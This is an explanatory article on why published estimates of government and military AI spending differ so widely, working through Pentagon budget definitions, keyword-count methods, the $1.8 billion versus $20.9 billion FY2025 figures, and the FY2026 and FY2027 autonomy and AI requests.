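# Why estimates of government and military AI spending diverge so widely

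## What a figure for government AI spending can include

Governments pay for artificial intelligence (AI) by funding research in universities and military laboratories, buying software and the computers that run it, investing in private companies, and employing people to build and use AI systems. Analysts have published many estimates of the total, chiefly for the United States and China. Estimates for the same country and year can differ tenfold or more.

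The US Department of Defense put its AI request for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) at $1.8 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn't request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024). A few months later, the market research company Deltek reviewed the same request and arrived at a total of $20.9 billion in *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024).

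Anyone estimating government AI spending has to decide what counts as AI, which kinds of cost and which level of government to include, how many years to cover, and at what stage to count the money. They also have to convert foreign budgets into dollars. The resulting figure is the money attributed to AI under those choices, and it has no clear meaning unless the choices are stated with it.

### What counts as AI

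The Pentagon alone has several definitions of AI. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects them. The department's 2018 AI strategy applies the term to machines that can do work that ordinarily requires human intelligence, a boundary that shifts as machines take over more of that work. A former office director at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, preferred "a programmed ability to process information", which, read literally, includes payroll software. The five-part definition in Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 includes any artificial system designed to act rationally.

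The related term "autonomy", meaning a system's ability to act without moment-to-moment human control, causes at least as much trouble. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, separates automated systems, which follow fixed rules, from autonomous ones, which choose among courses of action based on their own assessment of the situation. AI often provides this ability, but AI and autonomy don't always go together. Software that translates captured documents is AI with hardly any autonomy, and an unmanned boat can hold a course for days on conventional control software. Budgets for autonomy also differ from budgets for AI, because money for autonomy often goes mostly to vehicles and other hardware.

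Konaev and colleagues measured the overlap between AI and autonomy spending by searching budget descriptions for keywords and adding up the entries that matched. Their autonomy list included "robot", "swarm", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and their AI list included "machine learning", "computer vision" and "image processing". More than two-thirds of the research money that matched the AI list also matched the autonomy list, but less than a third of the autonomy money matched the AI list. For fiscal 2018 to 2020, their narrowest entries total about $5.9 billion for AI and $15.5 billion for autonomy, so an estimate that combined the two would be nearly three times as large as one that counted AI alone.

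Konaev and colleagues warn that programme managers, knowing how much interest AI attracts, may have added the term to descriptions of work that involves little AI. No list of terms can fix this weakness in the method.

### Which costs, whose budget, how many years

Many published figures cover only research, but defence budgets define research broadly. The Pentagon's account for research, development, test and evaluation received $143.7 billion in regular funding for fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Of this, $18.9 billion went to basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, the part a university scientist would recognise as research. Another $51.8 billion paid for upgrades to systems already in the field or cleared for full production.

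Moving that boundary changes the reported totals even when the work stays the same. Starting with the fiscal 2018 budget, the White House budget office stopped counting those upgrades as research and development. The Pentagon's share of all federal research and development was nearly half under the old rule and about 41 percent in fiscal 2022 under the new one, according to a footnote in the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022).

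The accounts for buying equipment, running it and paying people are separate from the research budget. Once an AI tool has left the laboratory, most of its costs fall under those accounts. The research accounts also omit some of the cost of research itself, including certain personnel costs in direct support of military research, according to the federal science statistics agency, NCSES.

Estimates also differ in whose budgets they count. An American total might cover only the Pentagon or include every federal agency. A Chinese total might cover only the central ministries or include provinces and cities, which have their own programmes and investment funds.

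Estimates also cover different lengths of time. Konaev and colleagues put the military's basic AI research at between $7.4 billion and $9.1 billion over the seven fiscal years from 2018 to 2024, the last few of which were only plans at the time. The average is little more than $1 billion a year, so a reader who mistakes the total for one year's spending will overstate the annual figure sevenfold.

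### The stages of public money

Public money passes through several stages, and each produces a figure that someone can quote. The first is often an announcement, which by itself commits nobody to anything. In the United States, the formal process starts with the President's request to Congress for money. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reports in *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) that almost two years can pass between a military laboratory proposing a project and the money arriving.

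Congress then passes two kinds of law that newspapers easily confuse. An authorisation act sets up or continues a programme, and it may state that a certain sum "is authorized to be appropriated" without providing any of it. Most defence programmes get their money from an appropriation, which gives an agency the legal power to commit funds. The agency creates an obligation when it signs a contract or makes some other binding promise to pay, and payment follows. A guide from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explains this sequence, using a Pentagon equipment contract as its example of an obligation.

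In its guide to budget concepts, the White House (2026) calls payments the measure of government spending. By that standard, neither a request for AI funding nor an appropriation is spending. The gap between stages can be large. In fiscal 2025, the US government as a whole had authority to commit $7,602 billion and paid out $7,011 billion, some of it for commitments made in earlier years. Payments for major purchases can come several years after the government commits the money. The same dollar can therefore appear first as a request, then as an appropriation and later as a payment, and anyone who adds figures from different stages will count it more than once.

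Budget requests probably get the most attention because they come first and are complete. Congress has passed all its regular appropriations on time for only three fiscal years since 1977, so a final figure to compare with the request may not exist for months.

Estimates can also differ in whether they include reconciliation money, which Congress provides through a special budget bill outside the yearly appropriations. In 2025 Congress provided $156.2 billion for defence this way, available until September 2029, and the Pentagon indicated that $37 billion of it was for research. The Congressional Research Service leaves the $37 billion out of its $143.7 billion figure for fiscal 2025. Another analyst could reasonably include some of it, but would then have to decide which year to count it in. When a request relies on a reconciliation bill that Congress has yet to pass, the money may never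 arrive.

Contracts also have a ceiling. For the federal government's public spending data, OMB and Treasury's *Amount of Award, Federal Action Obligation, Non-Federal Funding Amount* (2015) defines the amount of an award as the sum agencies have obligated so far, and the potential total value as the sum they could obligate if they took up every option, such as an extra year of service. For open-ended contracts, under which an agency places orders as needed, the procurement database records an estimate of all the orders the agency expects to place. A ceiling helps a company estimate the size of a market, but it may differ greatly from what the company eventually receives.

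### Where AI sits in budget documents

AI spending is harder to count than spending on ships or salaries, because AI is usually part of something else. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) gives the example of an AI-enabled surveillance system. The system's budget line is likely to include the surveillance platform, communications equipment and pay for staff or contractors, and will rarely show how much of the total went on AI research.

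The way budgets are organised makes this worse. The White House groups federal spending by purpose, such as national defence or transport, and deliberately ignores the means used to achieve it, including AI. The Pentagon organises its budget by organisation and weapon. Under its *DoD Financial Management Regulation*, each major new system gets its own budget line, so the software that steers a new vehicle tends to be included in the vehicle's line.

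That line is a program element, the largest unit in the Pentagon's research budget documents. The department sends Congress a list of program elements with each year's request, as in the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2024), and explains them in justification books. A program element contains projects, and projects contain smaller pieces that Konaev and colleagues call components. The fiscal 2020 books for the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA held 143 program elements, 674 projects and 2,312 components for the early stages of research alone.

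An analyst has to choose the budget level at which to count AI spending, and each level misleads in a different way. The description of the Air Force's University Research Initiatives, a program element worth $1.15 billion over seven years, lists AI as one of many research topics, along with nanotechnology and sensor networks. None of the program element's six components contained a term from the AI list. The whole $1.15 billion therefore counts as AI research at the program element level, but none of it does at the component level.

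Counting by program element can also understate AI spending. For fiscal 2018 to 2020, the Navy's AI research came to $1.4 billion by program element and $2.5 billion by component, because much of the work was in program elements whose descriptions didn't mention AI. DARPA's total was higher by program element ($3.1 billion) than by component ($1.6 billion). Across all the services, these differences happened to cancel, and both methods gave about $5.9 billion. When Konaev and colleagues counted every matching program element in full and added the matching projects and components they found elsewhere, the total rose to about $11.6 billion. They advise treating such totals more as a sign of priorities than as a measure of spending.

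Officials with full access can produce better figures, but theirs are incomplete too. An official in the Pentagon office that oversees research told GAO that its data collection captures only about 70 to 80 percent of the military services' current technology projects. Colleagues said they had trouble getting the services to tag their data usefully, and the office had not yet decided how to classify work that falls under two or more technologies, as much military AI does.

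China publishes far less. Its Ministry of Finance reports national spending on science and technology under broad headings such as basic research, applied research, administration and the popularisation of science, none of which is specific to AI. For 2018 the ministry reported 832.7 billion yuan, but Acharya and Arnold could trace only 523.9 billion to specific lines. The remaining 308.8 billion yuan, more than a third, had no stated purpose. Like earlier scholars, Acharya and Arnold presume that at least some of it was military. Researchers estimating American spending therefore have to decide which of thousands of descriptions to believe, but for China they have to assume what share of a few large totals went to AI.

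### Converting yuan into dollars

Acharya and Arnold give the ministry's 832.7 billion yuan as $120.7 billion, converted at the market exchange rate of about 6.9 yuan to the dollar. This rate, the price at which banks trade the two currencies, is the right one for purchases from abroad, such as a shipment of American chips.

The market exchange rate is less suited to converting salaries. If an engineer in Chengdu earns half as much in dollars as one in California and does the same work, the market rate makes the Chinese laboratory look half the size of the American one. Purchasing power parity corrects for this by converting at the rate that would let the same money buy the same goods in both countries. If, for illustration, what costs one dollar in the United States costs four yuan in China, the ministry's total would come to about $208 billion, over 70 percent more, with no change in the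 budget.

Neither market exchange rates nor purchasing power parity rates fit AI spending neatly. An AI programme pays local staff but buys hardware at world prices, and standard parity rates are based on prices across the whole economy, including haircuts and rent. The case for using the market rate instead of parity is stronger when a programme spends more of its budget on imported computing equipment and less on staff.

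### An invented drone programme

An invented example shows how much these choices can change a figure. A military drone programme costs $100 million a year, of which $5 million pays for vision software that recognises objects on the ground and the rest pays for airframes, engines, radios and crews. The contract runs for ten years and has a ceiling of $1 billion. Four careful analysts could count the programme in their totals as follows.

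| Rule | Question it answers | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
| Count only budget lines devoted to AI | How much does the government set aside for AI as such? | $0 |
| Count only the AI component | What does the AI inside military systems cost each year? | $5 million |
| Count in full every programme that uses AI | How large are the programmes that depend on AI? | $100 million |
| Count the ceiling of every contract that involves AI | How much could contractors earn from work involving AI? | $1 billion |

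All four rules are defensible, and none of the analysts has miscalculated. But a figure can mislead when people quote it without its rule, especially if they compare it with a figure for another country. If two rival states ran this same programme, and an analyst counted only the software in one and the whole programme in the other, the second would appear to outspend the first by twenty to one.

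## The Pentagon's 2025 AI budget, counted as $1.8 billion and as $20.9 billion

The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025. Deltek searched the same request for AI-related programmes and reached $20.9 billion, nearly twelve times as much. Both figures cover the same department, year and budget stage, and neither involves currency conversion, so the gap comes almost entirely from deciding which programmes count as AI and how much of each to include.

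The Department of Defense's *FY2025 Budget Request*, a set of briefing slides, lists the $1.8 billion as one item under a research budget of $143.2 billion. The slides explain in one sentence that the money is for AI capabilities on secure platforms, workforce development, and data management and modernisation across the department. They don't list the programmes, and officials could not immediately confirm or list them all when DefenseScoop asked. Some of the stated purposes are also broader than AI. For example, a well-kept database of spare parts is useful to a clerk with a spreadsheet as well as to an AI system that predicts breakdowns.

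Deltek's analysts instead searched the research and procurement requests for keywords and added up the budgets of the programmes they found. Research programmes account for $19.8 billion of the $20.9 billion total, procurement for about $1.1 billion and the defence health programme for $13 million. Leaving out procurement would hardly narrow the gap, since the research programmes alone come to eleven times the official figure of $1.8 billion. They make up about 14 percent of the whole research budget, while the official figure is equal to little more than 1 percent of it.

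Programmes that mix AI with other work matter far more. If a programme uses AI at all, Deltek counts its entire budget, because the published documents don't show how much of the money pays for AI. Deltek says this and warns that its totals are not the full AI budget of any part of the Pentagon. Its readers are companies looking for contracts, who may want to know about a large programme even if it includes only a little AI.

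This method makes trends hard to interpret. Deltek's total for 2025 was almost the same as for 2024 and $2.4 billion below the level enacted for 2023, even though the number of matching programmes had grown. Large cuts to one or two programmes in each service drove the fall, including the Army's work on missile defence integration and the Air Force's on aerospace vehicles. Deltek could not tell whether AI work in these programmes had lost any funding. If an aircraft programme lost $50 million for wing design, the AI total would fall by $50 million.

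### The official figures since fiscal 2020

The Pentagon has included an AI spending figure in most of its budget requests since fiscal 2020, but it has changed its description of what the figure covers.

| Fiscal year | AI request | Stated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $927 million | AI and machine learning |
| 2021 | $800 million | AI, with a separate $1.7 billion for autonomy |
| 2022 | $874 million | More than 600 AI efforts |
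| 2023 | None at first; $2 billion reported a week later | AI research |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI capabilities, workforce development, data management |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | The same as in 2024 |

The 2020 figure, $927 million, is the easiest to break down. Inside Defense found it in the Pentagon's budget overview, and FedScoop reported that it included two programmes with their own budget lines. Department of Defense budget pages show $208.8 million for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then a new office meant to spread AI across the services, and $221.2 million for Project Maven, which uses computer vision to find people, vehicles and weapons in drone video. Together they made up nearly half of the total.

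Konaev and colleagues give the figures for 2021, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported the one for 2022. When the Pentagon released its fiscal 2023 request in March 2022, its chief financial officer, Michael McCord, had no figure for AI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's largest ever RDT&E budget request reflects AI prioritization* (2022) quotes him as saying the department was "still arm wrestling the database". Fox News reported a year later that the 2023 request had included no dollar amount for AI. Yet about a week after the request's release, Garamone's *Austin* (2022), an article for the Pentagon's own news service, put AI research in the request at $2 billion, without a breakdown.

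The $2 billion is hard to reconcile with another official count for the same year. Federal agencies report their computing research to a coordinating programme called NITRD, and the Pentagon began including its AI research in fiscal 2023. Deltek's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022) puts the request for AI research across the whole government at $1.8 billion. The Pentagon's own figure was larger than this total, which included the Pentagon. The two counts must follow different rules, but neither source explains the difference.

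The official figure doubled from 2022 to 2024. Some of the increase may reflect growth in AI work, but the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2023) describes the 2024 sum as also supporting workforce development and data management. Without a list of programmes for each year, outsiders can't separate growth in AI work from any increase due to counting more activities as AI. The figure stayed flat in 2025. Pentagon officials attributed this to legal caps on defence spending and told DefenseScoop that AI was still a top priority.

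### How a keyword count works

The 2020 study by Konaev and colleagues lists its search terms and reports results under several rules, so it shows how estimates like Deltek's are made.

They first limited the study to basic, applied and advanced research in the fiscal 2020 justification books of the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA. This excluded nearly half of the Pentagon's official AI figure for that year, because the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Project Maven had their budget lines elsewhere.

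Next they recorded the description and cost of every program element, project and component in those books, and searched the descriptions for 99 AI terms. Some terms, such as "deep learning", clearly refer to AI, but others, such as "pattern matching" and "information retrieval", also describe ordinary software. The search matched 13 of the 143 program elements, 62 of the 674 projects and 287 of the 2,312 components.

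The choice of terms also accounts for some of the overlap that Konaev and colleagues found between AI and autonomy spending. The AI list includes "autonomous vehicle" and "autonomous navigation", and the separate autonomy list includes "autonomous", so any description that matches one of those AI terms also matches the autonomy list.

The last step was to add up the money by component, by program element, and as a maximum that draws on every level without counting any dollar twice. The component total comes closest to spending on the AI work itself, but it is probably too low because some projects have no cost breakdown by component.

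For AI research in fiscal 2018 to 2020, the results in billions of dollars were as follows.

| Type of research | By component | By program element | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Applied | 2.9 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Advanced | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Total | 5.9 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

The two totals of $5.9 billion agree by accident, as both the rows and the figures for the separate services show. Counting by program element nearly doubles the amount for basic research and leaves out most of the amount for advanced research, and these errors roughly cancel out.

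A plausible cause of the pattern is that program elements for basic research tend to cover many fields of science, and their descriptions name AI among them. In advanced research, which moves towards field tests and hardware, most of the AI money was in program elements whose descriptions contained no AI term.

Three large program elements account for about 80 percent of the money for basic AI research. DARPA's Defense Research Sciences was to cost $2.9 billion over seven years, and 19 of its 50 components matched the AI list. Those 19 cost $483 million over the three years for which the budget books list costs by component. If spending was even across the seven years, the whole program would cost about $1.2 billion over three years, so roughly two-fifths of the money went to components that mention AI. The same calculation for the Navy's program of the same name gives a little under three-fifths.

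The share is zero for the third, the Air Force's University Research Initiatives, because AI appears only in the programme's general description. At an even rate of spending, three years of the programme would cost about $490 million. The Air Force's AI total by program element was $481 million, so this one programme probably supplied nearly all of it. If so, almost none of that money is in the Air Force's total by component, $642 million, even though the two totals are fairly close in size.

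Deltek's count is closer to the program element method than to the component method, and Deltek searched a wider part of the budget. That largely explains why its figure is so far above the official one.

### Programmes relabelled as AI

The results of a keyword search also depend on the words people choose when they write the budget descriptions. In *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* (March 2019), Cornillie, an analyst at the market research service Bloomberg Government, tested how much those choices had affected the count. Cornillie searched the Pentagon's research request for five terms: artificial intelligence, machine learning, deep learning, neural network and predictive analytics. Of 6,664 budget activities, 346 matched, with a combined value of $4 billion. Adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" raised the totals to 678 activities and more than $7.9 billion.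 The Pentagon's official AI figure for that year was $927 million.

Cornillie's $4 billion is about twice the average of roughly $2 billion a year that Konaev and colleagues found by component. Most of the difference comes from offices and agencies that they left out, including the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where Cornillie found $1.3 billion. For the military services and DARPA alone, Cornillie counted $2.1 billion. Konaev and colleagues used twenty times as many search terms but applied them only to the early stages of research, while Cornillie searched all of it. These two differences seem to have roughly offset each other.

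A search for the same five terms had found only 123 activities worth $1.4 billion in the request for fiscal 2019, so AI research appeared to have almost tripled in a year. Cornillie suggested that the Pentagon might have been spending heavily on AI for fear of falling behind its rivals, or that officials might have been exaggerating the AI in their programmes to attract funding, which the technology industry calls "AI-washing".

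Of the 346 matches, 92 were new activities, which accounted for about $1 billion. The other 254 had existed the year before. More than 70 of these had no recognisable AI component in the 2019 request but included AI terms by 2020.

More descriptions appear to have changed than the 70 Cornillie counted. Only 123 activities of any kind matched in 2019, so at least 131 of the 254 must have gained one of the five terms since then. Cornillie's narrower figure presumably leaves out activities whose earlier descriptions referred to AI in other words. The 2019 count should have included those activities, so part of the apparent growth was a correction.

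New wording doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, because a team may really have added machine learning to an existing analytical tool, as Cornillie acknowledges. Even then, counting the whole activity classifies all the older work as AI from that year on. The evidence shows that a large part of the increase came from existing programmes, but outsiders can't tell from the descriptions alone how much of the programmes' work had changed.

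Reorganisation can produce the same illusion without any change of wording. Project Maven began in 2017, but the budget line that received $221.2 million in the 2020 request shows no money in earlier years, so the programme looks new. Forecast International's *Budget Trends and the Future of AI in U.S. Defense* puts appropriations for the Pentagon's central AI office at $10.3 million for fiscal 2022 and $320.4 million for fiscal 2023. In between, the Pentagon had merged several existing organisations into a new Chief Digital and AI Office, so much of the thirtyfold increase may have been money that other offices used to receive.

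### AI that a search does not find

The opposite error, missing AI spending, is harder to measure because a search can't detect AI work in a programme that never mentions it. In the Navy's Defense Research Sciences programme, for example, more than half of the components matched the AI list but neither of the two projects did, so a search of only the project descriptions would have found no AI.

Weapons and vehicle programmes can also include AI work that isn't evident from their names. The Army's technology programme for its next combat vehicle, for example, contains an AI and machine learning project that develops software to let vehicles manoeuvre by themselves. An analyst who read only the names of the program elements would miss this project.

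According to the 2025 budget slides, Replicator, an initiative to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, "does not have a specific funding line". The services were to prioritize such systems within their existing budgets. An analyst would have to find each purchase separately, and some of the systems might rely on conventional control software that doesn't count as AI. The slides also list $1.4 billion for linking command and control across the services, a likely use of AI, separately from the $1.8 billion, but don't indicate whether the two sums overlap.

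Search terms also go out of date. The list that Konaev and colleagues published in 2020 includes "neural network" and "natural language processing" but not "large language model", the usual name for the systems behind today's chatbots, so a search using that list would miss a programme described only by the newer term. A search of public documents also can't find programmes whose descriptions are secret.

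The $11.6 billion that Konaev and colleagues call a maximum is the most they could find with their search terms in the early-stage research of five organisations, so it is not an upper limit on military AI spending. Deltek searched more of the budget, but its count also misses classified programmes and any AI that the published descriptions don't name.

### Why no official total settles the matter

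In October 2018 Patrick Shanahan, then the deputy defence secretary, admitted that the Pentagon could not yet measure its AI spending better than an outside analyst with a word list, although it should be able to, since it can see its own classified programmes and question the people who run them. When reporters asked how much the department spent on AI, Shanahan first said that the biggest effort under way was to account for money spent on cloud computing, the rented storage and processing power on which many AI systems run. On AI itself, Shanahan said, "I can't give you a finite estimate", because the definition was so broad. Atherton, who covered the briefing for the defence news site C4ISRNET, concluded that finding the AI in the budget would mean examining every software purchase.

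The Pentagon later began an inventory of its AI activities. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the first version left out classified work, which officials promised to address in later phases. GAO found that the department had no overall plan for completing the inventory. Its seven recommendations included a plan covering both the inventory and AI budget data, and common terminology, since offices that define AI differently will report different things.

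The Pentagon agreed with all seven recommendations, and GAO now lists six as implemented. The chief digital and AI officer issued a memo on shared terms in September 2023. After a presidential order on AI the following month, the White House budget office asked the Pentagon how it planned to track its AI investments. GAO accepted the resulting plan as meeting its recommendation on the inventory. The remaining recommendation calls for guidance on who is responsible for what when parts of the department work together on AI. In August 2026, officials expected to finish that guidance by April 2027.

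The Pentagon has made progress, but GAO closed the inventory recommendation because the Pentagon had produced a plan, not because it had completed an inventory or published a total. In March 2024, six months after the memo on terminology, officials still could not immediately list what was in the $1.8 billion.

Part of the difficulty is that no single office controls the money. The Army, Navy and Air Force draw up their own research budgets. The office meant to oversee research across the department told GAO that the services send it only top-line figures and that it generally has less than two weeks to review them. It also lacks the legal power to certify a service's research budget as adequate, though Congress has given other Pentagon offices similar power over budgets for testing, cybersecurity and information technology.

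Research office officials told GAO that the services respond slowly, worry about how others will use the data and don't seem to have a complete view of their own technology portfolios. Air Force officials replied that the office already gets more data than it has the staff to analyse. The regional and functional commands, which run military operations, have also begun investing in technology, and the services and the research office might not see that spending.

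In its coverage of GAO's investigation, The Washington Times (2026) reported that AI, hypersonics, advanced computing and space technology each received more than $1 billion in 2025, and that the research office knew of only about 70 to 80 percent of what the services were developing "in these areas". In GAO's report, however, the 70 to 80 percent figure is one official's estimate for the services' technology projects in all fields combined.

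The estimate therefore gives no rate for AI, and it counts projects, not dollars. If the missing projects are mostly small, the office may know where nearly all the money goes, but a few expensive ones could leave much more of it unaccounted for. Dividing a known AI total by 0.7 or 0.8 to correct for missing spending would have no basis. The $1 billion figure also warrants caution, because GAO's data on such technologies cover only early-stage research in the Army, Navy and Air Force.

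GAO suggested that Congress consider giving the research office the power to certify budgets. The three services objected that this would cause delays and extra work. The office has started a pilot to extract technology spending directly from the services' budget submissions, so that it would no longer depend on the services to report it. The pilot could eventually give the Pentagon a consistent count of its AI research, but officials will first have to write down a rule for dividing mixed programmes.

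### What the two figures measure

The $1.8 billion is what the Pentagon presented as AI in its 2025 request. It includes some data management and workforce development, and the Pentagon has not published the rule it used to decide what to count. The $20.9 billion is the total budget of the unclassified research and procurement programmes in which Deltek found AI, including their spending on everything else. The AI in those programmes probably costs well below $20.9 billion, but nobody can calculate the amount from the public documents.

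## The Pentagon's 2026 and 2027 requests for AI and autonomy

The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026, and some of the trade press reported this as AI spending. Only about $1.2 billion of it was for software and related technology. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group office, $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, and over $74 billion for drones and defences against drones. These add up to about $187 billion, but that total counts nearly all of the $54.6 billion twice, because it is also included in the $74 billion. Most of the 2027 money depended on a reconciliation bill that Congress had not passed by early December 2026.

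### The $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026

When the Pentagon released its 2026 request in June 2025, a senior official said it was the first to give autonomy its own category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported how the Pentagon divided the autonomy funding.

| Part of the request | Amount |
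|---|---|
| Aerial drones | $9.4 billion |
| Vessels on the water | $1.7 billion |
| Underwater systems | $734 million |
| Ground vehicles | $210 million |
| "Enabling capabilities" such as autonomy software | $1.2 billion |

These parts add up to $13.2 billion, and rounding could explain the difference from the official total. About 90 percent of the money was for various kinds of vehicles.

The $1.2 billion is only a rough measure of spending on the software. It includes technology that links the vehicles to one another, which need not involve AI. It leaves out any navigation or recognition software that a manufacturer builds into a drone and includes in the price, because that cost is counted under vehicles.

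The aerial category also covers "remotely operated" aircraft, so it can include drones that a crew on the ground flies. Defense One (2025) listed the main drone programmes in the request, including $26.7 million for the MQ-9, which is flown this way, and $305.5 million for the MQ-25, which refuels Navy jets in flight. Another $789.4 million was for prototypes of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and need far more autonomy. All but $111 million of that depended on a reconciliation bill, which Congress passed that year.

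The press soon gave the category a different name. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, described the $13.4 billion as a separate budget line for autonomy and AI systems. In July, CDO Magazine (2025) called it a record investment in AI and autonomy and also said it had a dedicated budget line. But CDO Magazine also reported an additional $200 million for AI and automation technologies, which suggests that the Pentagon had not meant the larger sum as its AI budget.

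The Pentagon evidently added up its total from many programmes, as there was no single budget line. In *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, Sherman (2025) searched the budget documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated" and found the terms in the descriptions of 348 lines, 62 of them for procurement.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

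In 2025 the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to take over from Replicator, the earlier initiative to buy thousands of cheap drones. The group tests drones and control software with the companies that make them. It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and for 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reported that only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion was reconciliation money.

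The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, divided the $53.6 billion into five parts in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying drone units in contested areas | $13.5 billion |
| Software and interfaces that let machines work together | $4.5 billion |
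| Personnel, training and exercises | $4.3 billion |

The software share is about 8 percent, close to the 9 percent for enabling capabilities in the 2026 request. The supply money would pay for leased sites and thousands of modular containers, and the drone defences would protect more than 250 sites. Some of these defences may well use AI to spot incoming drones, but the Pentagon has published no breakdown showing how much of the money would go to AI.

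All $53.6 billion is in a single program element of the research budget and equals more than a third of the Pentagon's total research funding for fiscal 2025. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees the Pentagon's planning of forces and resources, defended this choice at a briefing covered in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. He argued that drone technology changes within weeks, so the group would buy small batches of many products instead of a large lot of one. But Jay Hurst, the acting comptroller, said at the same briefing that the drone money was going into "existing systems and technologies". An analyst who counted the program element as research on autonomy would therefore include finished drones, shipping containers and the cost of training crews.

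The comparison with 2026 is also misleading because the Pentagon describes the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment, while the $225.9 million was for one year. The budget documents don't give the number of years the $53.6 billion covers, so nobody outside the Pentagon can work out a comparable annual figure.

### How the drone totals overlap

Three other drone figures contain some or all of the same money. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) puts the request for autonomous and remotely operated systems at $54.0 billion, including $39.2 billion of the group's reconciliation money. It also lists $20.6 billion for defences against drones, including the remaining $14.4 billion.

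The two categories total $74.6 billion. This matches the figures Hurst gave reporters of $53.6 billion for the new drone effort and another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced aircraft.

The briefing slides, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), give almost the same total, "over $74B", but divide it differently. They list $20.6 billion for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems" alongside the $53.6 billion. In the overview book, $20.6 billion is the total for counter-drone work, and more than two-thirds of it is already in the $53.6 billion. The slide may contain a copying error, or two different sums may happen to be equal. The discrepancy changes the total by only $0.4 billion, but a reader comparing the documents could easily take the two $20.6 billion figures for the same item.

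Adding the published figures together is a bigger mistake. MeriTalk reported the $53.6 billion, $54.0 billion and $20.6 billion figures in consecutive paragraphs, with notes on how they were related. A reader who missed the notes and added all three would get $128.2 billion, which counts the whole $53.6 billion twice.

For 2026, DefenseScoop reports $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone work, or $16.5 billion in all. The $74.6 billion for 2027 is four and a half times as much. Without the multi-year reconciliation item, the 2027 figure is $21.0 billion, a little over a quarter more than in 2026. That increase is approximate because the 2026 figure also included some reconciliation money.

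### The $46 billion AI arsenal

The $58.5 billion for AI is mostly separate from the drone money. The overview book lists these parts:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| "Sovereign AI Arsenal" | $46.0 billion |
| Putting AI into platforms, systems and workflows | $6.8 billion |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion |
| Research and development of AI techniques | $2.2 billion |
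| Not listed | $1.2 billion |

The Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network are part of joint command and control, the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. The Pentagon's budget summary first describes the $58.5 billion as an investment in AI and joint command and control, but a later chapter calls all of it AI. The 2025 request listed joint command and control separately from the official AI figure of $1.8 billion. The two AI totals therefore cover different spending, and dividing one by the other would not give a valid growth rate.

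The arsenal consists mainly of computing capacity. The Pentagon says its units have been buying clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, one at a time, without connecting them. The $46 billion would pay for government-owned supercomputers in protected data centres, regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, and containers of computers that forces could take into the field. Contractors would own and operate some of the capacity. The intelligence agencies would share the arsenal, so it isn't purely a military expense.

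According to a table at the end of the Department of War document, $33.7 billion would go to procurement and $12.3 billion to operations. None of the money is in the research budget, so an estimate of AI spending based on research alone would leave out the Pentagon's largest AI item.

A search of budget line titles would also miss most of it. Only one of the three lines, worth $4.2 billion, has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. The largest is called "Major Equipment, OSD", after the Office of the Secretary of Defense. It holds $29.5 billion for the arsenal and $1 billion for an unrelated investment fund. The remaining $12.3 billion is in the general operations line of the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks. Defence Blog, a military news site, read the $4.2 billion line in the procurement request correctly but gave that figure, less than a tenth of the full amount, as the programme's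 cost.

As with the drones, the Pentagon calls the arsenal a multi-year investment but does not say how many years. If, for illustration, the money were available for four years, roughly as long as the 2025 reconciliation money, the average would be $11.5 billion a year.

### What Congress had done by early December 2026

The Pentagon's 2027 budget table includes $350 billion from a reconciliation bill that did not yet exist. The bill was to provide all of the money for the arsenal and 98 percent of the autonomous warfare group's request. Hurst told reporters that reconciliation gave the Pentagon more freedom over when to commit the money and suited one-off increases and fast-changing technology.

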